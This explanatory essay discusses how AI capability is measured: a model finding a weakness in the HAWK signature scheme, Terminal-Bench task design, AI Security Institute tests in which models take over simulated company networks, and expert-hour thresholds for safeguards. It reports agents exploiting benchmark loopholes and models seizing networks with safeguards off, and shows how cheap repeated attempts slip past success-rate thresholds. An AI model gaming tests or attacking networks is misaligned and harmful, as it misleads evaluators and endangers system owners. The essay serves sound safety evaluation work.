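HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had put it into use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme a day later, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude,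 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Halving a scheme's strength in bits cuts the work of attacking it by far more than half. For a scheme rated at 128 bits, the best attack falls from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2⁶⁴. A million computers that each perform a billion operations per second would need about 10¹⁶ years for the first attack and about five hours for the second.

The discovery did not change HAWK's design. HAWK's rating in bits had always been only an upper limit on how hard it was to break, just as the old *n*² method was only an upper limit for 3SUM. The two years of review were a reason to think that the limit was close to the true difficulty. They were good evidence of what human specialists could find with the tools they had, but much weaker evidence of what a new kind of solver could find. The two years also can't be compared directly with the 60 hours, because the reviewers had other work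 to do.

The $100,000 matters more to a would-be attacker than the years do. It would have been a small sum for a government that wanted to forge signatures. Designers could therefore report how much machine search a scheme has survived, as well as how much human review, although the machine search figure would go out of date whenever a stronger model appeared.

### How test designers choose a standard

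Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents that work through a computer's command line, uses human experts as its starting point for judging difficulty. The rules for its third version, as quoted in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, exclude any task that an average undergraduate could finish in under a few days, including typical course projects such as writing a simple compiler. This rule is easier to apply than a requirement that tasks be "hard", because it specifies a solver and an amount of time.

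The undergraduate rule can still mislead in both directions. It would admit comparing entries across a million lines of computer logs, which, according to the guide, would take a person days but takes a model seconds. It would exclude using a text editor, because people have little trouble with interactive programs, even though these can bring an agent to a halt. GPT-5 tended to open files in an editor called nano, then got stuck because it could not work out how to use it.

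Time limits have a similar problem. The guide's author, Ivan Bercovich, wrote a task in which the agent had to install Windows XP inside a simulated computer. The hard part was preparing an installation disc with dozens of settings, because any missing setting would bring up a window that the agent could not get past. The limit was two hours, but the installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes, however capable the agent was. The benchmark's organisers left the task out because it took too long to run.

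Bercovich also objects to "clerical" difficulty. An agent may solve a problem involving a set of invoices and then fail because it wrote a dollar sign where the test expected a plain number. Adding more invoices would raise the step count in proportion, but it wouldn't make it harder to find an approach or recover when something goes wrong, which are the abilities he wants to test.

Sometimes a task measures the wrong thing. The guide cites an audit of five public benchmarks in which agents could cheat on more than 15% of the tasks. On those tasks, a pass may show only how hard it is to find the loophole.

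Safety evaluators usually care about a particular harmful outcome. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and has AI models try to take them over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over its small, weakly defended network. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were taking over its hardest network in every run they completed, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The designers had hardened that network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over that network.

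The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence that the models can find and combine weaknesses without human help, but not that they could do so unnoticed at a company with a good security team.

### What a threshold in expert-hours catches and misses

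Suppose a company promises to add safeguards once a model succeeds at half of the hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. This rule is easy for officials and executives to understand, and the company can set it before it knows how well the next model will do. The rule should also trigger safeguards for a model that can carry out a long attack in which each step depends on the last, because in software and related work, how long a task takes people predicts fairly well whether AI will succeed at it.

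A success-rate threshold would miss a model that succeeds less often but is cheap to run. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt is well below the threshold, but ten independent attempts would give an attacker an 89% chance of at least one success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the institute's network was $168, so ten attempts at that price would cost $1,680. The true chance would probably be lower than 89%, since a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again, and a failed attack on a real network may alert its owners.

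Expert time also doesn't reflect how rare the expertise is. Some jobs take a specialist an hour but are impossible for almost everyone else. A rule based on expert time treats such a job as minor, although an untrained attacker would gain more from help with it than from help with a week of routine work. The rule can also overstate the risk from a model that passes the threshold mainly by reading logs quickly.

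The rule also does not cover tasks that no expert has completed. Before July, nobody could have given an expert time for the attack on HAWK, because the specialists who reviewed HAWK had not found one. An evaluator who includes only tasks with a recorded human time will leave out such discoveries, which may be the most dangerous.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its "Critical" rating for hacking by an outcome rather than in hours. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The UK institute says its December result supports this rating for both Astra models. Somebody still had to judge how closely a simulated network with no defenders resembles a real system, and the definition includes no number for that.
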